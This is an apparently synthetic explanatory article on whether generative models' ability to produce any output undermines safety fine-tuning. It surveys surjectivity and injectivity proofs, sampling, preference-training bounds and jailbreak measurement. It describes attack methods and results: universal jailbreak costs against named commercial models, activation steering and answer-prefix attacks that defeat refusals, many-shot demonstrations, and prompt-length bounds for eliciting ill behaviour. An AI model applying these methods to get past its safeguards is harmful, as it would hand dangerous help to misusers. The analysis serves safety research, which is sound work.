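# Does the Expressive Capacity of Generative Models Limit Safety Fine-Tuning? The Evidence and the Alternative Defences

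## How safety fine-tuning works, and what it means that a model can produce anything

Safety fine-tuning trains a generative model to refuse or avoid harmful requests. It follows pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. The model that pre-training produces is called the base model. Safety fine-tuning changes the base model's weights, the numbers inside the network, but not its design or vocabulary. The fine-tuned model could therefore still, in some sense, write the text it now refuses to write.

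Some researchers see this remaining capacity as a weakness of safety fine-tuning. In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that for several widely used network designs, almost every trained network has, for any given output, some input that produces it. They take this as further evidence that training for safety "is not a sufficient line of defense on its own". Whether this follows depends on what "can produce" means, and people use the phrase to make at least three different claims. Distinguishing these claims requires knowing how a language model gets from a prompt to an answer.

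### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 entries. The network first replaces each token of the prompt with an embedding, a vector of numbers. Embeddings lie in a continuous space, but typed text can produce only the scattered points that correspond to tokens. The network's layers then transform the vectors and output a score for every token in the vocabulary.

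A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For scores s_1, s_2 and so on, the probability of token i is

P(i) = exp(s_i / t) / Σ_j exp(s_j / t)

where t is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. As Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explain, a temperature below 1 moves probability towards the tokens that already have the most. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

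Suppose only two tokens can follow a harmful prompt: one that opens a refusal, with a score of 10, and one that opens a compliant answer, with a score of 4. At temperature 1, the compliant token has a probability of e^4 / (e^10 + e^4), which is 54.6 / 22,081, or about 0.25%. At temperature 2, it would be 4.7%. No finite score can make the probability zero, because an exponential is always positive. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) notes more generally that softmax necessarily gives some probability even to absurd continuations.

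Pre-training also discourages probabilities near zero. The loss on each observed token is minus the logarithm of its probability, which grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) argues that, to score well on unseen text, a model must therefore keep a little probability on words it has no particular reason to expect.

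Probabilities of exactly zero come from the sampler, the part of the program that picks the token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. In the example, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only the refusal, because its probability of 99.75% exceeds 95%, so compliance becomes impossible on that prompt.

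Relying on top-p sampling for safety would be a mistake. Hewitt and colleagues observed the same effect in harmless text. GPT-2 large, an OpenAI model from 2019, gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling at 0.95 deletes every other continuation. They considered this a defect and proposed a sampler with a much lower threshold, around 0.0009 in their illustration, which would keep the compliant token at 0.0025. These samplers are designed to improve prose. They remove improbable tokens whether or not they are harmful, so if a prompt swapped the scores of the refusal and compliant tokens, top-p sampling would delete the refusal.

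### Training a model to refuse

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a refusal or a safe reply, and train the model to predict that reply token by token, much as in pre-training.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. Many developers followed the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models. A separate reward model is trained on human judgements of outputs, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards outputs with high reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the reward model and the reinforcement learning. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. To build such pairs for safety, *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) sampled several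 answers to each harmful prompt from the model itself. When these included both a refusal and an unsafe answer, it marked the refusal as preferred.

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the answer distribution that preference training aims at:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model, usually the model at the start of this stage, gives to answer y on prompt x. The reward for the answer is r, the constant β controls how far the new model can move from the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. If we treat the two tokens above as whole answers and reverse their scores, the reference model starts with 4 for refusal and 10 for compliance. Training changes these to 10 and 4, or to another pair with the same gap, if the refusal earns 12β more reward than the compliant answer. The probability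 of compliance then falls from 99.75% to 0.25%, but not to zero, because the factor exp(r/β) is positive for any finite reward.

We can see how much safety fine-tuning achieves on an ordinary test by looking at Olmo 3, a family of language models whose developers published the whole training recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million example answers and 150,000 preference pairs in the recipe, on every kind of subject. One of the safety datasets supplied 10,957 of the answers and 2,203 of the pairs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage of training on two sets of harmful requests. The model answered each request once, and another language model judged the answers.

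| Stage of Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Final model | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Most of the drop in the unsafe rate came from training on example answers. Preference training then raised the rate, and the reinforcement learning that followed never brought it back to its lowest point. The base figures probably make the base model look safer than it is, because the judge looked for substantive help and counted rambling, useless continuations as safe. The safety data was also mixed with other training data, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to it.

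A model that refuses everything would score perfectly on such a test, so developers also measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, known as the false refusal rate. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta tuned its models on both rates at once and added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Training a model to refuse harmful requests can make it refuse many harmless ones too. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on a few hundred bare refusals cut Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests to 3% or less, but the model then answered under half of the harmless requests that looked suspicious. When the training answers instead gave a reason and left out the stock refusal, the model answered 60 to 75% of the harmless requests and still complied with no more than 6% of the harmful ones.

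Other defences leave the model's weights unchanged and act elsewhere in the pipeline. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the answer before it reaches the user. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an output filter that reads the prompt and the answer together. Constrained decoding acts after the model has scored the possible next tokens. At each step, the program gives probability zero to any token that would break a formal rule, such as the grammar of a programming language, and samples from the rest. Top-p sampling also sets some probabilities to zero, but in constrained decoding the formal rule determines which ones.

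### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-trained model produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works for most harmful requests in a domain, so an attacker who finds one does not need a new strategy for every request.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, they can read or change the weights and internal states, and can calculate which change to a prompt would most raise the probability of a chosen answer. Anyone who runs the weights on their own hardware also chooses the sampler, so they can turn off the top-p sampling that set the compliant token's probability to zero. They can also leave out the developer's filters.

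The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or of attempts for which it obtains a harmful answer. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, list what is needed to measure this rate: a set of harmful prompts, a method for transforming them, a system with particular decoding settings, and a human or automatic judge that marks each response as a success or a failure. They argue that many published comparisons fail because these ingredients differ. In the worked example, the same model and prompt can produce very different rates. If a tester draws one answer and counts the compliant token as success, the rate is 0.25%. If the tester draws 100 answers and counts the prompt as broken when any of them complies, the rate is 1 − (1 − 0.0025)^100, or about 22%.

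Developers often publish the complement of the attack success rate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model family, calls this refusal accuracy and averages it with other scores, including social bias. Readers cannot work out how often jailbreaks succeed from a single "safety" average like this.

### Three claims in one phrase

The claim that a model can produce a harmful text may mean that there exists an input to the network that yields it. This input can be any sequence of vectors, including one that no typed text could produce.

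The speaker may instead mean that the text has a probability above zero for a given prompt. With softmax and no truncation, this is true of every finite text on every prompt, including a bomb recipe and the exact wording of next week's newspaper.

The speaker may instead mean that a person can afford to find a text prompt that yields the harmful output. Whether that is true depends on people, budgets and access as well as on the network, and it is the claim that a guarantee against misuse has to refute. A proof that no input yields the output, or that the output has probability zero on every text prompt, would be more than enough. Without either proof, a developer may still be able to show that the search costs too much.

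An input can exist and still be hard to find. Jiang and Haghtalab call their theorem "an existential rather than a constructive statement", and it assumes direct control over the embeddings, which people who type prompts do not have. An input that makes a model repeat a harmful text may also already contain the text, in which case the attacker has learned nothing. Jiang and Haghtalab reply that jailbreaks turn up so often in practice that the difficulty of the search rarely stops an attacker. That may well be right, but the argument rests on experience with jailbreaks and does not depend on the theorem.

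Knowing that an answer has a probability above zero is also of little use without knowing how large that probability is. A particular answer of 300 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 5 × 10^-91, so no attacker could draw enough samples to expect to see it. However, harmful answers can be worded in many ways, and the probabilities of those wordings add up. If the chance of getting any one of them is one in 404, an attacker who draws 280 samples has an even chance of getting at least one. According to *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability, but a prompter with limited time, such as a working day, can reach only a smaller set of sentences.

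A positive probability also doesn't mean that some input makes the output the model's top choice. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022) explains how a token can have a positive probability on every input but never the highest, so a program that always picks the most probable token would never output it. Such tokens are rare in practice, and the paper reports finding them in only 13 translation models.

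The opposite error is to treat a low probability on one prompt as a safety margin. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) searched for short strings to put before Wikipedia passages, using Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. Adding at most ten tokens could make the model produce the true next token at least 97% of the time. Some of the tokens ranked least likely became the most likely with four added tokens or fewer. These were single tokens from models without safety training, so the result does not show that a short string can elicit a page of working instructions. Still, it is a reason not to take comfort in the 0.25%.

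Work on deployed systems tends to focus on how difficult it is to obtain harmful output. Clymer and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that risk stays below a stated threshold. Hired attackers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer records how long each harmful answer takes them. The developer then estimates how many would-be attackers, assumed to be novices with less than $30,000, would put up with that delay. The argument does not require harmful output to be impossible.

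In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) of the testing organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which they defined as one that succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. In July 2026 they ran 1,000 randomly assembled and 500 expert-guided jailbreaks against four commercial models, on requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none by either method for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could give only a lower bound on the cost for those two. That bound applies to an attacker who uses their toolkit, which excluded every method that adjusts an attack in response to the target's answers.

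## Proofs that every output has an input

A function is surjective if every possible output comes from at least one input. Doubling is surjective on the real numbers, because any number y is the double of y/2. Squaring is not, because no real number has the square −1. A neural network is also a function, and in a paper that first appeared in August 2025, Jiang and Haghtalab ask whether trained networks are surjective. If a network is surjective, every harmful output has some input that produces it, and safety fine-tuning has not removed any of those outputs.

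### Surjective for almost all weights

Whether a network is surjective can depend on its weights. With every weight at zero, many networks give the same output for all inputs. A proof that some weights make a network surjective would be of little use, because training might never reach them. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a design "almost always surjective" if, for all weight settings outside a set of measure zero, every output outside a set of measure zero has an input that produces it. Measure generalises length, area and volume. A line has measure zero in a plane, so a random point in the plane has probability zero of lying on it.

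The definition is useful only if training resembles a random draw from a continuous range of possibilities. Jiang and Haghtalab treat the finished model as such a draw because training starts from random weights and usually takes its data in random order. They assume nothing about the data or the training objective, so their results apply both before and after safety fine-tuning. Their central theorem doesn't need the random-draw assumption, because it holds for every setting of the weights.

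### The fixed-point argument

The theorem concerns a way of building layers that most current transformers share, called Pre-LayerNorm. A layer of this kind computes

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

The vector x enters the layer. LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length and then applies learned constants. The function f is the layer's learned computation, and the separate x is the residual connection, which carries the input past f unchanged.

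A one-dimensional analogue shows why such a layer can reach any target. Suppose the function is g(x) = x + 3 sin x and the target is 10. The term 3 sin x stands in for f(LN(x)) because it always stays between −3 and 3. This means that g(7) is at most 10 (it is about 8.97) and g(13) is at least 10 (it is about 14.26). Since g is continuous, it must equal 10 somewhere between those inputs, and it first does so near x = 7.36. The same argument gives an input between y − 3 and y + 3 for any target y. It would fail without the separate x, because 3 sin x never exceeds 3.

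In many dimensions, a path from one side of the target to the other can go around it, so the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead. By this theorem, any continuous function from a solid ball into itself maps at least one point to itself. The argument has four steps.

1. Normalisation limits the length of LN(x). It is at most √d·‖γ‖ + ‖β‖, where d is the number of coordinates and γ and β are the learned constants.
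2. Because f is continuous and receives only vectors from this bounded region, its output also has a greatest possible length, M.
3. Fix a target y and define F(x) = y − f(LN(x)). The output of F is never longer than ‖y‖ + M, so F maps the ball of radius ‖y‖ + M + 1 into itself.
4. By Brouwer's theorem, some x* satisfies x* = y − f(LN(x*)). Moving the last term to the other side gives x* + f(LN(x*)) = y, so x* is an input that produces y.

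In the analogue, F(x) is 10 − 3 sin x, and 7.36 is a point that F leaves in place.

The proof works for any continuous function f, trained or not, and any continuous normalisation with bounded output. Jiang and Haghtalab extend the argument from one vector to a sequence of vectors. A chain of surjective functions is itself surjective, so a GPT-style transformer, which is a stack of these layers, is surjective too.

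### Designs that are not surjective

The result can fail without the residual connection. Attention mixes information between positions in a transformer by replacing each vector with a weighted average of transformed vectors from its own and earlier positions. Jiang and Haghtalab describe a set of model weights, with positive measure, for which a position gives less and less weight to itself as its own vector grows. Making the input larger then doesn't make the output larger, and no input produces some combinations of outputs.

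Plain two-layer networks fail to be surjective for a simpler reason. Many use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the second layer computes an output coordinate by multiplying the results by only positive weights and adding a constant, that coordinate can never fall below the constant. A similar argument applies to GeLU, a smoother relative of ReLU. Linear attention, a faster variant of attention that omits the softmax, is almost always surjective even without a residual connection, though the proof is longer.

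Jiang and Haghtalab warn that choosing a design that is not surjective does not guarantee a safe model. A network may fail to be surjective because it cannot produce certain harmless outputs, while it can still produce every harmful one. In the ReLU example, the network cannot produce outputs with a low value in one coordinate, and there is no reason to expect the dangerous outputs to be among them.

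### Images and robots

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and correcting it in a series of steps. When the steps involve no further randomness, each one adds a correction to the current image, and the network that computes the correction usually begins with a normalisation. The theorem then applies to every step, so every image has some starting noise that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab cite Zeng and colleagues (2024), who constructed noise that yields harmful images, and add that training cannot remove such noise.

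An attacker can use this result only if they can set the noise. If the service draws the noise itself, the attacker has to rely on chance, and the theorem puts no lower bound on the probability of the right draw. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that training may leave some outputs reachable only through very large or highly atypical inputs.

In the robot case, a policy network receives observations and outputs actions. In the design that Jiang and Haghtalab analyse, a new observation arrives before each action, so the attacker can correct course at every step. The proof finds a suitable observation for each action in turn, which shows that almost any sequence of actions follows from some sequence of observations. Jiang and Haghtalab consider this more serious than the text case, because an attacker may know exactly which path a drone must fly to do damage. That seems right, but the proof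 allows the observations to be any vectors, while a real attacker has to produce them through the robot's cameras and other sensors. Jiang and Haghtalab mention playing the robot a video clip. The theorem doesn't establish whether any clip would create the required vectors, which depends on the sensors and how their readings are encoded.

### From embeddings to typed prompts

For language models, the gap between the theorem and an attack is wider. The theorem's inputs are vectors in embedding space, and its outputs are the vectors that leave the last layer. Getting from an output vector to a token is fairly easy. The score of token i is the dot product of the final vector b with the token's vector h_i. If h_i has a larger dot product with itself than with any other token's vector, making b a large enough multiple of h_i brings the probability of token i as close to 1 as desired.

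Jiang and Haghtalab tested their result on GPT-2 with 45 target texts. Twenty were sentences of 7 to 37 words from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2 was trained. The other 25 were strings of 2 to 50 random words. For all 45, they found input vectors that made the last layer yield the text. The search took about 10 seconds per token on one A100 graphics processor.

The search required white-box access, because it used the model's weights to improve the input vectors and fed those vectors directly into the network. The experimenters also supplied one vector for every token of the target and read the output at every position, whereas in ordinary generation the model continues by itself after the prompt, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next.

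Jiang and Haghtalab show that this difference matters. In an appendix they consider a transformer that produces an output vector b₁ from a prompt, then takes b₁ as its next input and produces b₂. Each layer adds only a bounded amount to the vector passing through it, so the whole stack moves the vector by at most a fixed distance C, and b₂ always lies within C of b₁. With g(x) = x + 3 sin x, for example, an output of 20 can't immediately follow an output of 10, because one more pass moves the number by at most 3. A transformer that takes its own output as input is therefore never surjective, whatever its weights, because it can't produce two successive vectors more than C apart.

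This limitation offers little reassurance, though Jiang and Haghtalab call it "arguably reassuring". It excludes pairs of vectors that are far apart, but each token corresponds to a whole region of vectors, so the model may still be able to produce every pair of tokens. A deployed language model also feeds back the embedding of its chosen token and discards the raw output vector. Jiang and Haghtalab have therefore proved neither that someone typing a prompt can make the model produce every text nor that any particular harmful text is out of that person's reach.

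### Counting prompts

With short typed prompts, a language model is very far from surjective, because there are far fewer prompts than possible outputs. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and decoding is deterministic, so each prompt leads to exactly one output. There are about 50,000^10, or 9.8 × 10^46, prompts of up to ten tokens, and 50,000^20 possible outputs of twenty tokens. Even if every prompt led to a different output, the prompts would reach at most about one in 10^47 of those outputs.

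This doesn't make the model safe, because nearly all of those outputs are gibberish. Suppose about 20 tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a text. There would then be about 20^20, or 10^26, sensible texts of 20 tokens, few enough for each to have its own short prompt. *Taming AI Bots*, the 2023 paper that treats prompting as a control problem, also considers only meaningful sentences. It calls a model controllable if every such sentence has some starting text that makes the model produce it with probability close to 1. Showing that a real model is controllable amounts to finding those starting texts.

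In experiments with Wikipedia passages, Bhargava and colleagues also found that strings of at most ten tokens could make a model output any one of the 75 likeliest next tokens at least 85% of the time. Anyone could type these strings, but finding the longer ones required white-box access, because the search used the model's weights to work out which changes to a string would help most.

Counting limits free embeddings as well, once we remember that computers store numbers to finite precision. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, consider prompts made of arbitrary vectors, known as soft prompts, and a model that always picks the most probable token. If the vectors have d coordinates and length at most r, and the model cannot distinguish inputs closer together than ε, then m prompt vectors can lead to at most

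(1 + 2r/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. For illustration, let d be 1,000 and 2r/ε also be 1,000. Each position then offers about 10^3000 distinguishable vectors, against 50,000 tokens. By this count, one extra token of typed prompt can extend the length at which all outputs remain reachable by at most one token, while one extra free vector can extend it by up to about 640. These are ceilings, but they give some idea of how much more control an attacker gains with white-box access.

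Meyer and colleagues also prove that any given transformer can produce only a finite set of outputs in this way, even with prompts of unlimited length. Beyond a certain length, the share of possible texts it can produce shrinks exponentially. Random sampling can't give any of the missing texts a probability above one half. Each token would need a probability above one half given the tokens before it, and a model that always picks the most probable token would then have produced the text.

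These results are consistent with the surjectivity theorem, which assumes exact real numbers, input vectors of any length and a fresh input vector for every output vector. But they show how much the theorem's claim about "every" output depends on those assumptions. Developers also can't rely on the unreachable texts for safety, because the proofs count them without showing which texts they are.

### What the input has to contain

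The counting limit no longer applies when the prompt is at least as long as the output. An obvious way to reach a text is then to include it in the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, but the attacker learns nothing from this. A company may still not want its product to print a threat or a slur on request, but that is a much smaller problem than a model that explains how to make a weapon.

The surjectivity theorem does not distinguish between these two cases. It holds even for an untrained network with random weights. Some embedding input makes that network print correct instructions for a dangerous procedure, but finding the input requires already having the instructions. Similarly, in the GPT-2 demonstration, the experimenters calculated the inputs from the newspaper sentences, which the model had never seen. Jiang and Haghtalab apply this to copyright and sensibly conclude that a model's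 ability to reproduce a passage does not prove that it trained on the passage, at least when someone can choose unusual inputs.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, study a network with a single attention layer and random, untrained weights. For any function in a broad class (roughly, functions without jumps), they construct a soft prompt that makes the network approximate that function at every query. Each vector in the prompt encodes a sample point and the function's value there. Attention then averages the stored values, giving the most weight to those from points near the query. More vectors give a better approximation. For a function with bounded slope on a two-dimensional surface, halving the error bound takes about four times as many vectors, ignoring logarithmic factors.

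Earlier results of this type relied on specially chosen weights, but Hsu and Lai show that random weights suffice with probability one. They describe pre-training as "optional" in this setting, which makes sense because the prompt holds all the information about the function. The attacker needs to control the embeddings and know the function's values beforehand.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that prompting with ordinary tokens is Turing-complete, which means that one fixed transformer, given the right prompt, can carry out any computation that a computer can. The prompt encodes a program, which the transformer executes by writing out the intermediate steps as text and reading them back to track its progress. Black-box access is enough, since the user only types the program and its input.

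Qiu and colleagues built the transformer in their proof by hand. Its arithmetic is exact, and its attention considers only the highest-scoring positions, a simplification of the softmax in real models. The proof therefore doesn't show that a prompt can make a commercial chatbot run any program. Even if one could, the attacker's gain would be limited. A short program can print a long result that its writer doesn't know, such as the first million digits of π, but it can't print the result of a laboratory experiment unless that result is in the program or the model, or follows from something that is. A user who lacks the necessary facts can get them only from a model that learned them.

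Jiang and Haghtalab say they deliberately separated reaching an output from knowing something, and that models with safety training are already capable, so the knowledge is there to be reached. They also suggest a way to connect the theorem to attacks that give the attacker new information. A harmful answer can be split into an opening a, which merely agrees to help, and a remainder b, which contains the dangerous content. The attacker knows a but not b. If some input forces the model to begin with a, the model may well continue with b.

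This describes many jailbreaks well. However, the theorem proves only the first half, that some input makes the model begin with a, and only for someone who can set the embeddings. The model's tendency to follow a with b comes from training. A network with random weights, forced to begin with a, would continue with noise. Experimenters have to measure how often a real model continues with b, and once they have, the theorem adds little.

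### Whether the theorem favours filters

Jiang and Haghtalab divide practical safety work into "train-for-safety", which includes safety fine-tuning, and "filter-for-safety", which checks what the model generates. Training is faster because the model does not spend time generating answers that a filter then rejects. They regard surjectivity as further evidence that training alone is not enough.

An output filter could still block harmful answers because it checks the answer itself, which is the same text whichever input produced it. The fact that every output has an input therefore doesn't help an attacker get past the filter. If the filter recognised every harmful text, none would get through, even though the model alone was surjective.

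Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem covers people who can set a language model's embeddings, but they usually have the weights on their own computer, so a filter is of little use against them. They can leave it out, change the weights, or start from a base model if the developer has released one. People who use a hosted service do face the filter, but they type text, which the theorem doesn't cover. Some services fall in between, such as an image generator that lets users supply the starting noise but keeps its output filter in place. The case for adding filters to an ordinary chatbot may still be strong, but it rests on how often jailbreaks succeed against trained models and against filters.

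### Internal states that no prompt produces

Some recent proofs about the map from typed prompts to the vectors inside the network establish injectivity rather than surjectivity. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Doubling is injective, but squaring is not, because 3 and −3 have the same square. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, almost surely, two different prompts never leave a transformer in the same internal state at the last token.

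Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their internal states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. One setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different states is therefore enough to show that almost all settings do, and they construct one. They then show that gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot move a region of positive volume into the set of weights where the two states are the same. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state.

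They also give an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the internal states it produced. It needs the states at every position of some layer, which requires white-box access or a leak from the system. "Invertible" in the title refers to this recovery and does not mean that every internal state has a prompt. A finite number of prompts fit into a model's context window, and they can produce only a finite number of states, which are isolated points in a continuous space, so nearly all the vectors that the surjectivity theorem makes reachable from free embeddings are unreachable from text.

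Injectivity also does not limit how many prompts can lead to a given harmful answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the injectivity result from internal states to the model's complete list of next-token probabilities. Two prompts with different lists can still have the same most probable token and go on to produce the same answer word for word. Both results treat weights and internal states as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

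Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, use injectivity to examine an attack called activation steering. The attacker adds a vector to the model's internal states while it runs, which requires white-box access. Removing a single direction in this way can stop a model from refusing, and researchers often take this as evidence that safety fine-tuning is fragile. Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no typed prompt can put the model into the same state as steering does. This holds both for random steering vectors and for those made in the usual way, by subtracting the model's average state on one set of prompts from its average on another. If an attacker designs the vector to match a prompt's state at one position, the states differ again at the next.

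They tested this on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They used ten harmful prompts for a vector that controls refusal and ten other prompts for one that gives the model an "evil" persona. The recovery algorithm reconstructed the original prompts from normal states, but it failed at the first token every time on steered states. When they took the nearest matching token at each position instead, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model answered it as it would without steering.

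The theorem does not show that prompts are unable to elicit the behaviour that steering elicits. It would hold equally for a random vector too small to change any word of any answer. The steered state would still match no prompt exactly, yet the original prompt would produce the same behaviour. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work, but in their own experiments prompting often had much the same effect as steering. When they put 32 to 64 demonstrations of harmful answers before a request, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, even though its internal states moved further from the steered ones.

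They also used 572 harmful requests to compare steering with a simple prompt attack that controls only the opening of the model's answer. They counted successes by matching strings in the answers, which does not measure whether the content was useful.

| Model | No attack | Prompt attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 55.9% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 47.7% | 77.4% | 100% |
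| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The last row shows a version of Llama that developers had trained to keep refusing while they disturbed its internal states. Steering still overcame its refusals in 91% of cases. The prompt attack never did, though a better one might have. For the other models in the table, both methods worked most of the time. An attacker's success at steering a model therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well the same attacker could do with prompts, and Mishra and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the two rates separately.

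## Proofs about probability: what fine-tuning leaves possible

Proofs of surjectivity do not address how likely a model is to give a harmful answer when someone types a prompt. Other proofs are meant to show that safety fine-tuning cannot reduce this probability to zero and that a suitable prompt can make it large. The first claim is easy to prove, but the second requires assumptions about the model, and most of the argument depends on them.

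### Why some probability always remains

Preference training usually maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. For simplicity, let the reference be the base model. On a given prompt, the base model gives answer y the probability p₀(y), and the trained model gives it p(y). The objective is

J(p) = Σ p(y)·r(y) − λ·Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/p₀(y))

where r(y) is the reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The earlier formula for preference training used β for this constant, but β has a different meaning below.) The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p₀, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

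The best possible p is the answer distribution from that earlier formula:

p*(y) = p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

A substitution shows why. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = λ·log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + λ·log Z. Putting this into J cancels p₀ and leaves

J(p) = λ·log Z − λ·Σ p(y)·log(p(y)/p*(y))

The first term does not depend on p, and the sum is again a KL divergence, so J is greatest when p equals p*. The exponential factor is never zero, so a model trained to the optimum has the same support as the base model, meaning that both give a probability above zero to the same answers.

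The logarithm in the penalty causes this. Adding a little probability to answer y changes J at the rate r(y) − λ·log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − λ, which grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. So however bad the reward for y, removing the last of its probability increases the penalty more than it increases the expected reward.

That remaining probability can be tiny. Suppose the base model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, the exponent r/λ for that answer is −20, and all other answers have a reward of zero. At the optimum, the harmful answer has a probability of about 0.001 × e^−20, or 2 in 10^12. An attacker who drew a billion answers would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing it.

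This calculation covers only one prompt. On a reworded request, the same answer has a different base probability and a different reward. If the base model gives the answer a probability of 0.5 under the new wording, and the reward model fails to detect the harm, the optimum leaves the probability at 0.5. An attacker would look for prompts like this one rather than use the original, where the answer's probability is 2 in 10^12.

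Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, call the penalty "exactly the problem", because it keeps the probability of harmful answers above zero. Their mathematics is right, but dropping the penalty would not bring that probability to zero. The optimum would then put all the probability on the answers with the highest reward, and a network that ends in a softmax can approach that optimum but never reach it.

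### How a prompt can shift the balance

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, set out conditions under which a short prompt can turn a rare behaviour into the usual one. They call their framework Behavior Expectation Bounds. It gives each sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measures a model by the average score of the sentences it produces. It then treats the model as a mixture of two distributions over text:

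P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved component and P₊ a well-behaved one. It may help to imagine two writers, one of whom the model picks at random before it starts a text. Three numbers describe the mixture:

- α is the weight of P₋ before any prompt.
- β measures how quickly the writing of P₋ gives it away. For each new sentence that P₋ writes, the logarithm of the sentence's probability under P₋ divided by its probability under P₊ is on average more than β.
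- γ is a negative number. The average score of P₋ stays at or below γ whatever the prompt.

A prompt changes the weights by Bayes' rule. The odds that P₋ is writing become

α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

If the attacker uses a passage from P₋ as the prompt, each sentence multiplies these odds by about e^β. For example, if log 1/α is 20 (α is about 2 in a billion) and β is 5, the weight of P₋ is 0.7% after three sentences, 50% after four and 99.3% after five. A tester who tried only prompts of up to three sentences would conclude that the model almost never misbehaves.

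The main theorem gives a prompt length that is enough to bring the average score below γ + ε, for any small ε:

(1/β)·(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

With log 1/α = 20 and ε = 0.1, the length is (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/5, or about 4.7 sentences, at β = 5, and about 1.2 sentences at β = 20. These inputs lie within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's early Llama models, 18 to 30 for log 1/α and 5 to 20 for β. Even training good enough to square α, from 2 in a billion to 4 in a billion billion, would raise the length at β = 5 to only 8.7 sentences.

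Unlike the surjectivity theorem, this result covers typed prompts. The prompt also does not have to contain the answer. It only has to resemble text from P₋, so an attacker could get information they did not already have, if P₋ contains it.

Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to three common safeguards. One is a system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator places before the user's text. If it consists of sentences typical of P₊, it raises the weight of P₊, and the attacker has to outweigh it. For a system prompt of m sentences, the guaranteed length grows by

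(β′/β)·m + (σ/β)·√(m/δ) + 1

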